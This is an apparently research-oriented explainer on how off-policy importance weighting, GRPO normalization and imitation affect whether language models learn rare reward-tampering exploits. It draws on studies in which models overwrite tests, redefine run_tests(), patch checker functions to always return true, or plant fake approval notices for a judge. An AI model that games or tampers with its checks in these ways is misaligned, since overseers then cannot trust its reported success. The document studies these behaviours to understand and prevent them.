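# Importance weighting, truncation and staleness when policy gradients learn from another policy's rare tampering

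## How another policy's tampering episode enters a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an update makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use this method heavily for mathematics and software tasks, where a checker or a test suite can do the scoring.

In many such systems, the model being trained did not generate the episodes it learns from. Generating text is slow, so training runs often have an older copy of the model produce episodes while the newest copy learns from them. Other methods use logs from a different model, or from the same model under a different prompt. This is usually called off-policy training. It becomes a safety problem when a few of the episodes earned their reward by interfering with the scoring, for example by overwriting the tests.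 Those episodes may then strongly influence a learner that would almost never tamper itself. The learner may also tamper far more readily than the older copy did, in which case the log contains very little evidence of that tendency.

The importance ratio largely determines how strongly another policy's tampering episode affects the gradient. This ratio is the learner's probability of the episode divided by the generating policy's probability of it. Weighting the episode by the ratio corrects exactly, on average, for the data having come from another policy, but practical algorithms depart from this weight. V-trace, a method from the IMPALA training system, caps it, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) drops a sample's gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favors. Stale data, generated by a copy of the learner many updates old, makes the ratios vary more.

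### From actions to a gradient

A policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action can be one token (a word or a piece of a word), but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat the entire response as a single action. An episode, or rollout, then has one probability and one reward R. The advantage is R minus a baseline b, an estimate of the policy's usual reward, so it measures how much better than usual the action did.

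REINFORCE, the plainest of the policy-gradient methods, makes this update after an action a:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇log π(a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size, and ∇log π(a) for the direction in which the parameters must move to make a more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy toward the action and a negative one moves it away. The justification is short. Expected reward is J = Σ π(a) R(a), and since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a),

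∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own actions, so one can estimate it by letting the policy act and averaging the results. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of ∇log π(a) under π is zero, so subtracting a constant baseline from the reward changes the noise in the estimate but not its expected value.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is commonly used to train language models on reasoning tasks. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, so GRPO does not need the separate value network that PPO trains to supply a baseline.

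### Tampering and the wider class of reward hacking

None of this guarantees that the reward tracks the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe a reward process that typically includes the function that computes the reward and the mechanism that gives this function information about the world. It may also include a channel through which the user updates the function. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences this process. Reward hacking is the broader class of cases in which the agent gets unintended reward for any reason, including by gaming a reward function that runs exactly as designed.

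A coding model that must pass tests hacks the reward without tampering if it hard-codes the expected answers, but tampers if it rewrites the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a language model write access to its own evaluation environment, and the model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements that always pass. The researchers built this as a stress test and do not present it as a typical production setup. Developers guard against the two behaviors differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluating each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's workspace could not carry over directly into the verifier. This isolation does not fix gaps in the tests themselves. The team also had a second model inspect passing submissions for signs of hacking, and gave zero reward to any it caught.

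The line between gaming and tampering is not always sharp. In comments on alignment researcher Alex Turner's post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one reader raised the case of an AI that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another reader considered the timer an input to the reward function, much like a camera, rather than a part of it. This is still tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, which includes corrupting the function's inputs. Turner claims in the post that observed misbehavior in language models is almost all gaming. He counts only 8 edits in 33,000 trials, or about one in four thousand, in the Anthropic experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead a model step by step toward editing its own reward function. That rate is reason enough to study what a training algorithm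 does with rare events.

A policy gradient is computed only from rewards and probabilities, so the arithmetic is the same for tampering and gaming. In the numerical example that follows, the high-reward action is defined as tampering.

### The importance-sampling identity

Call the policy that generated the data the behavior policy, μ. The learner needs an average over its own actions and has only μ's. For any quantity f(a),

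E_μ[ (π(a)/μ(a)) f(a) ] = Σ μ(a) (π(a)/μ(a)) f(a) = Σ π(a) f(a) = E_π[ f(a) ]

The μ's cancel. When f is (R − b) ∇log π(a), the left side is an average over logged data and the right side is the learner's own gradient. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the off-policy gradient in this form in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. The ratio only multiplies each sample's contribution to the gradient, an interpretation central to the analysis in *VESPO* (2026). This weight is above one when the learner gives the action a higher probability than μ did, and below one when the probability is lower.

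The cancellation works only if μ gives nonzero probability to every action that π might take. If π sometimes tampers but μ never does, the log contains no tampering episodes to reweight, so the sum leaves out tampering. The weighted average then estimates something other than the learner's gradient, and collecting more data from the same μ does not fix this.

Meeting the condition guarantees only that the estimate has the right mean. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) analyzes policies with bell-shaped (Gaussian) action distributions, where every action is possible under every policy. Even so, the weights have infinite variance once the variance of the behavior policy μ is half the learner's or less. The learner then visits regions that μ reaches so rarely that no finite log is long enough to make the average reliable.

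### One state, two actions, two logs

Let there be a single situation with two actions. Honest work pays 1 and tampering pays 10. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, which sets the probability of tampering through the usual S-shaped curve, π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). From here on π and μ without an argument mean the probability of tampering under the learner and under the behavior policy. Expected reward is 10π + (1 − π) = 1 + 9π. The slope of π in θ is π(1 − π), so the true gradient is

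9π(1 − π)

The REINFORCE form gives the same gradient. For this policy, ∇log π(a) is 1 − π for tampering and −π for honest work, so the expected gradient is π·10·(1 − π) − (1 − π)·1·π = 9π(1 − π).

In Log A the behavior policy tampers in one episode out of ten (μ = 0.1) and the learner in one out of a thousand (π = 0.001). The ratio is 0.01 for a tampering episode and 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, for an honest one. With exact weights and no baseline, tampering contributes 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.999 = 0.00999 to the average gradient and honest work subtracts 0.001. The total is 0.00899, which matches the identity 9π(1 − π) at π = 0.001. Without the weights, tampering contributes 0.1 × 10 × 0.999 and honest work subtracts 0.0009, for a total of 0.998. This is about 111 times the push toward tampering that the learner's own behavior would produce.

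In Log B the probabilities are reversed, with μ = 0.001 and π = 0.1. The true gradient is 0.81, and giving each tampering episode its exact weight of 100 recovers it, but all of the upward push then comes from one sample in a thousand. Without weights the average is −0.091, so the learner moves away from tampering even though tampering earns ten times the reward.

The change of sign in Log B has to do with the missing baseline. If V is whatever constant one subtracts from the reward, and r̄ = 1 + 9μ is the mean reward in the log, the unweighted gradient works out as

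9μ(1 − μ) + (r̄ − V)(μ − π)

The last term pushes the learner to imitate the behavior policy whenever V is below the log's mean reward. In Log B, the behavior policy tampers less than the learner does, and with V = 0 this imitation outweighs the reward signal. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) derives a similar cloning term for samples with capped weights. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, treat V as a parameter to set deliberately in off-policy REINFORCE. Under exact weighting, the baseline does not change the average gradient and serves only to reduce noise.

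If V is set to the log's mean reward, as in group-based methods, the imitation term vanishes, leaving 9μ(1 − μ), which does not depend on π. This is the behavior policy's own gradient, and the learner applies it unchanged. The result is 0.81 for Log A, about 90 times its exact value, and 0.00899 for Log B, about a ninetieth of its exact value.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy's chance of tampering, μ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
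| Learner's chance of tampering, π | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Importance ratio of a tampering episode | 0.01 | 100 |
| Gradient with exact weights | 0.00899 | 0.81 |
| Gradient without weights, no baseline | 0.998 | −0.091 |
| Gradient without weights, mean-reward baseline | 0.81 | 0.00899 |
| Effective sample size, share of the data | 90% | 9% |

Yao and colleagues show the general version of this result with three actions that pay 0, 0.8 and 1, which their behavior policy picks with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The unweighted update multiplies each action's advantage by its frequency in the log, so it pushes hardest toward the action that pays 0.8, and the learner converges on that action instead of the one that pays 1. Similarly, the frequency of tampering in another policy's log can matter as much as its payoff.

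Exact weighting does not prevent tampering. The true gradient 9π(1 − π) is positive at every π, so a learner that follows it also ends up tampering, but more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and no sampling noise, a learner starting from π = 0.001 needs about 1,100 exactly weighted steps to reach a 50% chance of tampering. On Log A, without weights and with the mean-reward baseline, it needs about 85. Without weights or a baseline, the learner moves toward a fixed point where tampering has probability 10μ/(1 + 9μ), or 53% for Log A. This fixed point is the behavior policy with each action's probability multiplied by its reward and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *Off-Policy RL* derives the same limit for a learner that keeps training on one fixed generator.

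A real tampering episode is a long text, and its ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If the learner gives every token of a 500-token run 0.92% less probability than μ gave it, the ratio for the whole run is 0.01, the figure in Log A. According to *VESPO*, the variance of the full product grows exponentially with length. Yao and colleagues report that practical implementations typically weight each token by its own ratio instead, which biases the gradient. The bias is large in this case, because each token's contribution to the gradient would be weighted by about 0.99, while the exact correction would weight it by 0.01. If the two policies differ only at one decisive token, perhaps the one that opens the test file, per-token weighting applies the 0.01 to that token alone and counts the rest of the run in full.

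### Effective sample size

Weights as uneven as those in Log B mean that a few episodes do most of the work. The standard measure is the effective sample size, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in *Stable Asynchrony* as

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. It equals the batch size when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For a large log, the effective share of the data is 1/E_μ[w²], as in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For Log A, E_μ[w²] is 0.001²/0.1 + 0.999²/0.9 = 1.109, so about 90% of the data is effective. For Log B, it is 0.1²/0.001 + 0.9²/0.999 = 10.81, so about 9% is.

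According to Huang and colleagues, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly that of a single sample divided by the effective sample size. This approximation assumes that weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. A rare tampering action badly violates that assumption, because the episodes with the unusual weight also have the large gradient. In Log B, the formula predicts an estimate about 3.3 times as noisy (in standard deviation) as one from the learner's own data, but the actual factor, without a baseline, is about 10. In Log A, the formula predicts slightly more noise than on the learner's own data, but the actual noise is a tenth as much, because μ supplies many tampering episodes and the weights shrink each one's contribution.

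Effective sample size can also mislead when it is computed from a single batch, because it is highest when the batch contains no tampering. A batch of 256 episodes from Log B has a 77% chance (0.999^256) of containing none. All the weights are then equal, and the computed effective sample size is 256, the maximum. A single tampering episode in the batch lowers it to about 11.

### What the exact weight leaves changed

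An unbiased gradient has the right average over many batches. Individual batches can look very different from the ones the learner would have produced.

If the learner of Log A gathered its own data in batches of 256 episodes, only 23% of batches would contain any tampering. Each tampering episode would add 10 × 0.999/256, about 0.039, to the batch gradient, which is more than four times the long-run mean of 0.00899. In the other 77% of batches, the gradient would be 0.001 in the opposite direction. A batch of the same size from Log A contains about 26 tampering episodes on average, and the chance that it contains none is around two in a trillion. Exact weights reduce each tampering episode's contribution by a factor of 100, to 0.00039, so the mean gradient stays the same but tampering contributes a small amount to nearly every batch instead of a large amount to a few.

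Over a long run of small steps, the mean gradients add up and the two regimes have much the same effect, but over a short run they differ. A learner training on its own data has a 46% chance of not encountering the exploit in three batches. In that case, a developer who stopped there, or who had patched the environment in the meantime, would have a model that had never trained on the exploit. With Log A, there is no such chance. The means are also equal only for the raw gradient. Any later step that treats large and small gradients differently, such as a cap on update size, reduces the occasional push of 0.039 from the learner's own data but leaves the small, steady gradients from Log A unchanged.

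Log B shows the opposite pattern. Without a baseline, 77% of its weighted batches push the policy away from tampering by 0.09, and each of the rest pushes it toward tampering by at least 3.4, more than four times the true gradient. A learner gathering its own data at π = 0.1 would have seen about 26 tampering episodes in every batch and made steady updates.

### Turner's argument and borrowed episodes

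A well-known argument about what reinforcement learning does to an agent depends heavily on whether the agent ever encounters the exploit. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a trained agent does not by default come to want reward. The essay originally claimed that in policy-gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On that account, an agent that earned reward by thinking about trash and putting it away becomes more likely to do both again, and thoughts about the reward signal grow stronger only if they were already producing rewarded actions. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim about the computations that precede reward and replaced it with the weaker claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so shapes the agent's cognition.

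Much then depends on which actions the agent explores. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy typically require the agent to try everything, and Turner replied that no sensible agent will try everything, including tampering. In the comments under the essay, Quintin Pope pointed out that if an agent never explores in some direction, there is no gradient in that direction. Oliver Sourbut agreed, except that an untried action can still become more likely through generalization from other actions. One commenter described an agent that avoids tricking its overseers specifically so that training will not reinforce the habit, and Turner called this plausible. Paul Christiano was not persuaded that incomplete exploration could have such a large effect. Christiano thought training would still favor policies that choose actions for their reward, unless reward and task completion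 coincide perfectly in practice.

Both sides were discussing an agent that learns from its own actions. When a logged tampering episode comes from another policy μ, the reasoning that led to the overwritten tests took place in μ, but the gradient ∇log π(a) is the learner's. It strengthens whatever in the learner would make that text more probable. If μ is a copy of the learner from a few updates ago, this is probably close to the reasoning in μ, and the update is nearly the same as learning from its own action. If μ is a different model, or the same model under a prompt that invited the hack, the two may have little in common, and the learner can acquire the behavior without having done the reasoning behind it.

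Abstaining from tampering also no longer reliably protects the learner from having it reinforced, and whether it does depends on the importance weights. Suppose the learner's chance of tampering falls to one in a million. Under exact weighting, the mean push falls with it, to about 0.000009, whatever the log contains, so an agent that avoids the exploit remains nearly as safe from reinforcement as Pope's remark implies. Without weights and with a mean-reward baseline, the push from Log A is still 0.81, the same as at one in a thousand. This is consistent with Turner's reply that the update depends on "the collected data distribution", which is the agent's own experience in Turner's examples but another policy's in off-policy training.

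## What on-policy training does with a rare exploit: judge loopholes, Countdown-Code and SimHack

Exact importance weights only restore the learner's own gradient, which can itself lead to tampering. Several experiments from 2026 measure how quickly a rare exploit takes over when a language model trains on its own fresh responses.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Its only reward was the verdict of a second model, the judge, which compared each answer with the reference. Some judges accept "{" or "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer. They collected 14 families of such patterns and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. This is exploitation of a flawed reward rather than tampering, because the judge runs as designed and the policy only gives it a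 bad answer. A few patterns come close to tampering, such as a fake system notice telling the judge to approve.

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of responses per training step, 256 in their runs. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

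The original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers raised the rates by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the percentages rotated across three seeds. The same judge therefore scored the same pattern at three propensities, which separates the effect of propensity from that of the judge's weakness.

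The study has 36 main runs with seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four judges on both hard and easy problems, nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeding. Each run used GRPO with clipping at 0.2 and 0.28 and lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The researchers counted exploitation as starting when wrong answers that shared one pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by five percentage points, provided the rise held at the next evaluation.

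Exploitation began in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in six of those runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five it had neither. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. On hard problems, ten patterns above that level did not take off, and in nine of those cases a pattern with higher exposure took off instead in the same run.

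Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. If onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, the time to reach it should fall as one over exposure, and this is close to what happened. The fit for onset step t and exposure x is

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

which gives about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 at an exposure of 4.

With batches of 256 episodes, Log A's learner would have an exposure of 0.256. Extrapolating the fit far beyond the 300 steps it is based on would put onset at about step 1,150. If the learner trains on the log without weights, its exposure rises to μ's 25.6. Exact weights bring it back to 0.256.

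Exploit strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, much more than an accident would produce. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure favored one pattern while either propensity or the false-positive rate favored the other. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, but earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. In four further runs they blocked one pattern by rule, and in three of these exposure correctly predicted which of the remaining patterns would come first.

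### What a lone reward is worth in a group of eight

Exposure counts rewards but does not say how hard each one pushes. In GRPO the push depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to a share q of the eight responses and 0 to the others. The mean reward is then q. Each rewarded response lies 1 − q above the mean and each unrewarded one lies q below it, so the sample variance is

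[8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q²]/7 = 8q(1 − q)/7

Dividing 1 − q by the square root of this variance gives the advantage of a rewarded response:

(1 − q)/√(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If only one of the eight responses in a group is rewarded, q is 1/8 and its advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. This calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7, one less than the group size. *SPPO* (2026) derives it for groups of any size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) divides by the full group size instead, which makes every advantage about 7% larger.

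| Rewarded responses out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded response | Advantage of each unrewarded response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

The division also removes the effect of the reward's size. In the running example, one tampering episode among seven honest ones gets an advantage of 2.47 whether its reward is 10 or 1.1. The advantage depends only on that episode having a higher reward than the others and being the only one that tampered.

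A lone reward does not produce the largest update, however. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, a group's update equals its reward standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient directions of the rewarded and unrewarded responses. For the same difference, a group with one rewarded response in eight therefore gets an update about 66% as large as an evenly split group's, compared with 44% if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. The division thus gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses get the same reward, a bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized.

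Group normalization also introduces a small error even when the importance ratios are exact, because the ratios reweight each episode but the group's mean and standard deviation still come from μ's episodes. In the running example with groups of eight, the learner of Log A would get an average GRPO gradient of 0.00247 from its own groups and 0.00218 from μ's groups with exact ratios. For Log B, the gradients are 0.196 and 0.222. These errors of 12% and 13% are small compared with the factor of about 80 between the unweighted gradient and the learner's own in both logs.

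### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues split their problems by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. Hard problems had one or two successes, and easy ones had five to seven. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem pool, a pattern became much more common on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become more common.

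Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for little of this relative difference. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without that division the advantages would be 0.77 to 0.81 and 0.33 to 0.39, still a ratio of about two to one.

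This comparison leaves out the exploits that the judge rejects, which push the policy away from the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is proportional to

(f − q)/√(q(1 − q))

The result is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the average response in the group. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" on 63% of problems. The expression is 1.03 for a hard prompt with q = 0.21, but −0.02 for an easy prompt with q = 0.64, because the judge already accepts ordinary attempts about as often as the exploit. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, and the resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked the flat patterns on easy problems lower. Their hard and easy pools also drew on different problem sources, so difficulty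 may not be the only cause.

The expression also accounts for one exploit displacing another. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, q rises toward that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. In two of the runs with light seeding, "{" took off first, at step 40, but "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. The exposure of "Thought process:" was below 1.5 at the start, so exposure measured before training can miss the exploit that a run ends with.

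### Imitation raises the learner's own rate

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the exploits were tampering and arrived by accident, unlike those Lyu and colleagues planted. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it may edit both. It earns the main reward if the test passes, while a separate check, not used in training, records whether the arithmetic is right. The model can overwrite the test so that it always passes, which is plainly tampering. It can also leave the test alone and change the target to a number it can reach. This also counts as tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it corrupts what the test reads.

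Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were hacks, which o4-mini produced unprompted when it could not find an answer. The filter could not remove them because a solution with an overwritten test passes. It removed only failures, so it probably raised the share of hacks slightly.

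Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on o4-mini's solutions and trained them again. All began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, and those that learned the exploit did so within 100 steps. Hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its responses in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%.

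In a control run, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model came to solve about 78% of problems correctly. With the dataset size fixed at 2,000 examples, hacking began earlier when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the data than when they made up 5%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models resistant to hacking at 1.2%, reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three of these higher proportions.

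In practically all of its hacks, the fine-tuned 7B model overwrote the test, which is one of the methods in o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The two models differ in size as well as in training, but the contrast suggests that imitation passed on a particular method along with a tendency to hack.

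Imitation can do this because it applies no importance weight. For each demonstration, fine-tuning moves the parameters along ∇log π(a) at full strength, however unlikely the learner was to produce it. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this update as a policy gradient over the learner's own samples. The reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and the weight is 1/π, which is larger for demonstrations the learner was less likely to produce.

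With the two actions of the running example, imitating a teacher that tampers with probability μ gives an average gradient of

μ(1 − π) − (1 − μ)π = μ − π

and the learner settles at π = μ. Let the teacher tamper 1.2% of the time and the learner one time in a million. An exact importance ratio would divide the effect of each tampering demonstration by 12,000. Imitation counts it in full, and the learner ends up tampering 1.2% of the time. At 256 responses per step its exposure is then 3.1, above the lowest value at which Lyu and colleagues saw a pattern take off.

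After that, the learner samples its own episodes, so every importance ratio is 1 and weighting corrects nothing. The exploit rate it got from the teacher is now part of its own policy, and the ratios don't show where its probabilities came from.

Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by the learner's probability for that token, which cancels the 1/π. In the two-action example with π = 0.001, this would shrink the push of a tampering demonstration from about 1 to about 0.001. The change generally improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, code and image-and-text tasks, but they did not test whether it stops the learner from picking up hacks.

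*OPD Before RL* (2026) compares imitation with on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes the responses and the teacher supplies the training signal. Both models then went through reinforcement learning against a judge that used a scoring rubric. The imitation model increasingly exploited a flaw in the judge by asserting that its answers met the rubric without supplying the content. By step 600, an automatic filter flagged 75.2% of its responses for such claims, compared with 1.7% for the on-policy model. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for bare claims, the imitation model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the on-policy model's score barely changed. The two warm-up methods differ in more than their weighting, so the result is consistent with the account above but does not isolate the effect of weighting.

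### What the starting rate leaves open

Khalifa et al. and Lyu et al. both found that more seeding leads to more or earlier exploitation. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a developer could use a model's hacking rate before training to predict when exploitation will take off. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for using an arbitrary word, a deliberate flaw that the model could exploit without tampering. In stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of responses at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that rarity delays an exploit but does not prevent it.

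These figures also show that 1.92 is not a general threshold. At 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the lowest value at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, yet it had nearly taken over within 100 steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was a hundred times theirs, which probably explains much of the difference.

Task difficulty also had a different effect. In a second set of runs, where the secret word was "silver", the hack reached half of all responses at step 38 when the visible task was nearly impossible, at step 47 when it was trivial, and at step 77 when the model could still improve at it. Easy tasks gave little protection here, whereas in the judge experiments they gave complete protection over 300 steps. The reward structure can explain the difference. Prime Intellect added the bonus for the word to the task reward, so when every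 response solved the task, only the word made one response's reward differ from another's. A judge that wrongly accepts "{" gives it no more reward than a correct answer. In the running example, tampering earns ten times the reward of honest work, so easy honest work would not protect the learner there either.

The largest collection of runs, from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), is evidence against predicting onset from the starting rate alone. It contains 325 GRPO runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. In 305 of them the exploit was tampering. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of that function. The other 20 runs rewarded any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt, so a model could exploit the weak test without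 tampering by hard-coding those outputs. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. In the tampering runs, hacks include failed attempts to tamper and correct solutions that come with a rigged test.

Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. Even with the same starting policy, onset shifted with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt. More responses per prompt could make onset earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a better chance of sampling a rare hack. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard also led to early onset. They suggest this is because the hard prompts then come together late in training, when correct solutions are too scarce to compete with the exploit. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found on hard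 prompts.

Chance also plays a large part. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset of five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator had a lower average error, 11.3% over eight recipes. It tracks the probability that each prompt yields a correct answer, a hack or something else, and it learns from ten runs of the small model how a reward on one prompt changes behavior on the others. Both methods show an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all were assigned the final step by default. The simulator's error averages 12.9% over the other seven. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings, which in real training delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

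None of this contradicts the result on exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where all patterns share the same learning rate, prompts and group size, so exposure can predict which exploit comes first. Predicting when it comes requires knowing the rest of the training setup, and their timing formula was off by about a third in the lightly seeded runs.

### Groups that never sample the exploit

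A rare exploit can also lose ground before training ever rewards it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyze this for rare correct answers. Let s be the chance that a response earns reward and τ the chance that it does so in one particular rare way. For a group of N responses, the probability that the group produces an update but contains no example of the rare behavior is

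(1 − τ)^N − (s − τ)^N − (1 − s)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare behavior is absent. The other two terms remove the groups in which all or none of the responses earned reward, because those groups produce no update.

The formula uses only rewards, so it applies equally to an exploit that earns the same reward as a correct answer. With s = 0.2 and an exploit with τ = 0.001, the probability that a group produces an update without containing the exploit is 32% for groups of two, 82% for groups of eight and 97% for groups of 32, then falls to 77% at 256 and 36% at 1,024. It is low for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large ones because they usually contain the exploit.

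Such updates can reduce the exploit's probability. Plyusov and colleagues use a simplified model with a fixed list of possible actions. In that model, when the sampled actions earn positive reward on balance, every action that the group did not sample loses some of its score. Sampled successes therefore gain at the expense of unsampled ones. One of the judge runs may show this happening to an exploit. At the start of the run, the policy produced one pattern in only 0.6% of responses, although the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. A more frequent pattern spread first, and the rarer one disappeared even though the judge would have accepted it more often.

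Results on Qwen2.5-7B follow the same curve, again for correct answers. Plyusov and colleagues measured how often at least one of 256 attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds, which depends on rare solutions. The rate was 75.0% after training with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32.

Their remedy multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the share of the group's responses that were rewarded and γ is usually 0.5, so groups with many successes count for less. It raised the figure for groups of eight to 70.3%. With γ at 0.5, a group with one rewarded response in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. The rule depends only on q, so a lone exploit on a hard prompt would benefit as much as a lone correct solution.

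When another policy generates the responses, that policy's exploit rate determines how often a group contains the exploit. In Log A, 0.8% of groups of eight sampled from the learner would contain at least one tampering episode, compared with 57% of groups sampled from μ.

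## Measured importance weights of exploit episodes: the EleutherAI and Wordle experiments

The running example assumes an importance ratio of 0.01 or 100 for a tampering episode. Two experiments from 2026 measured such ratios on real exploits, one over stretches of a model's reasoning and the other over the moves of a word game. Both used the ratios to estimate how a model behaves, and neither trained a model on the weighted episodes. But a policy gradient would use the same weights, so a log that gives a poor estimate would also give a poor gradient.

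### Borrowed reasoning as a probe for rare exploits

The research group EleutherAI wanted to detect that a model was learning an exploit before the exploit appeared in ordinary samples. It tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding problems. Each problem came with a checker with one deliberate flaw, and a hint about that flaw. An attempt counted as an exploit if it passed this checker but failed a secure one.

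Most of the ten exploit types used for testing take advantage of a flawed reward, for example by returning the string "ERROR_CODE_42", which one checker counts as a pass. Some of the fourteen types used for training involve tampering, such as patching the checker's comparison functions so that they always return true. The subject learned to exploit through supervised fine-tuning on the training types, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers saved copies of it during fine-tuning.

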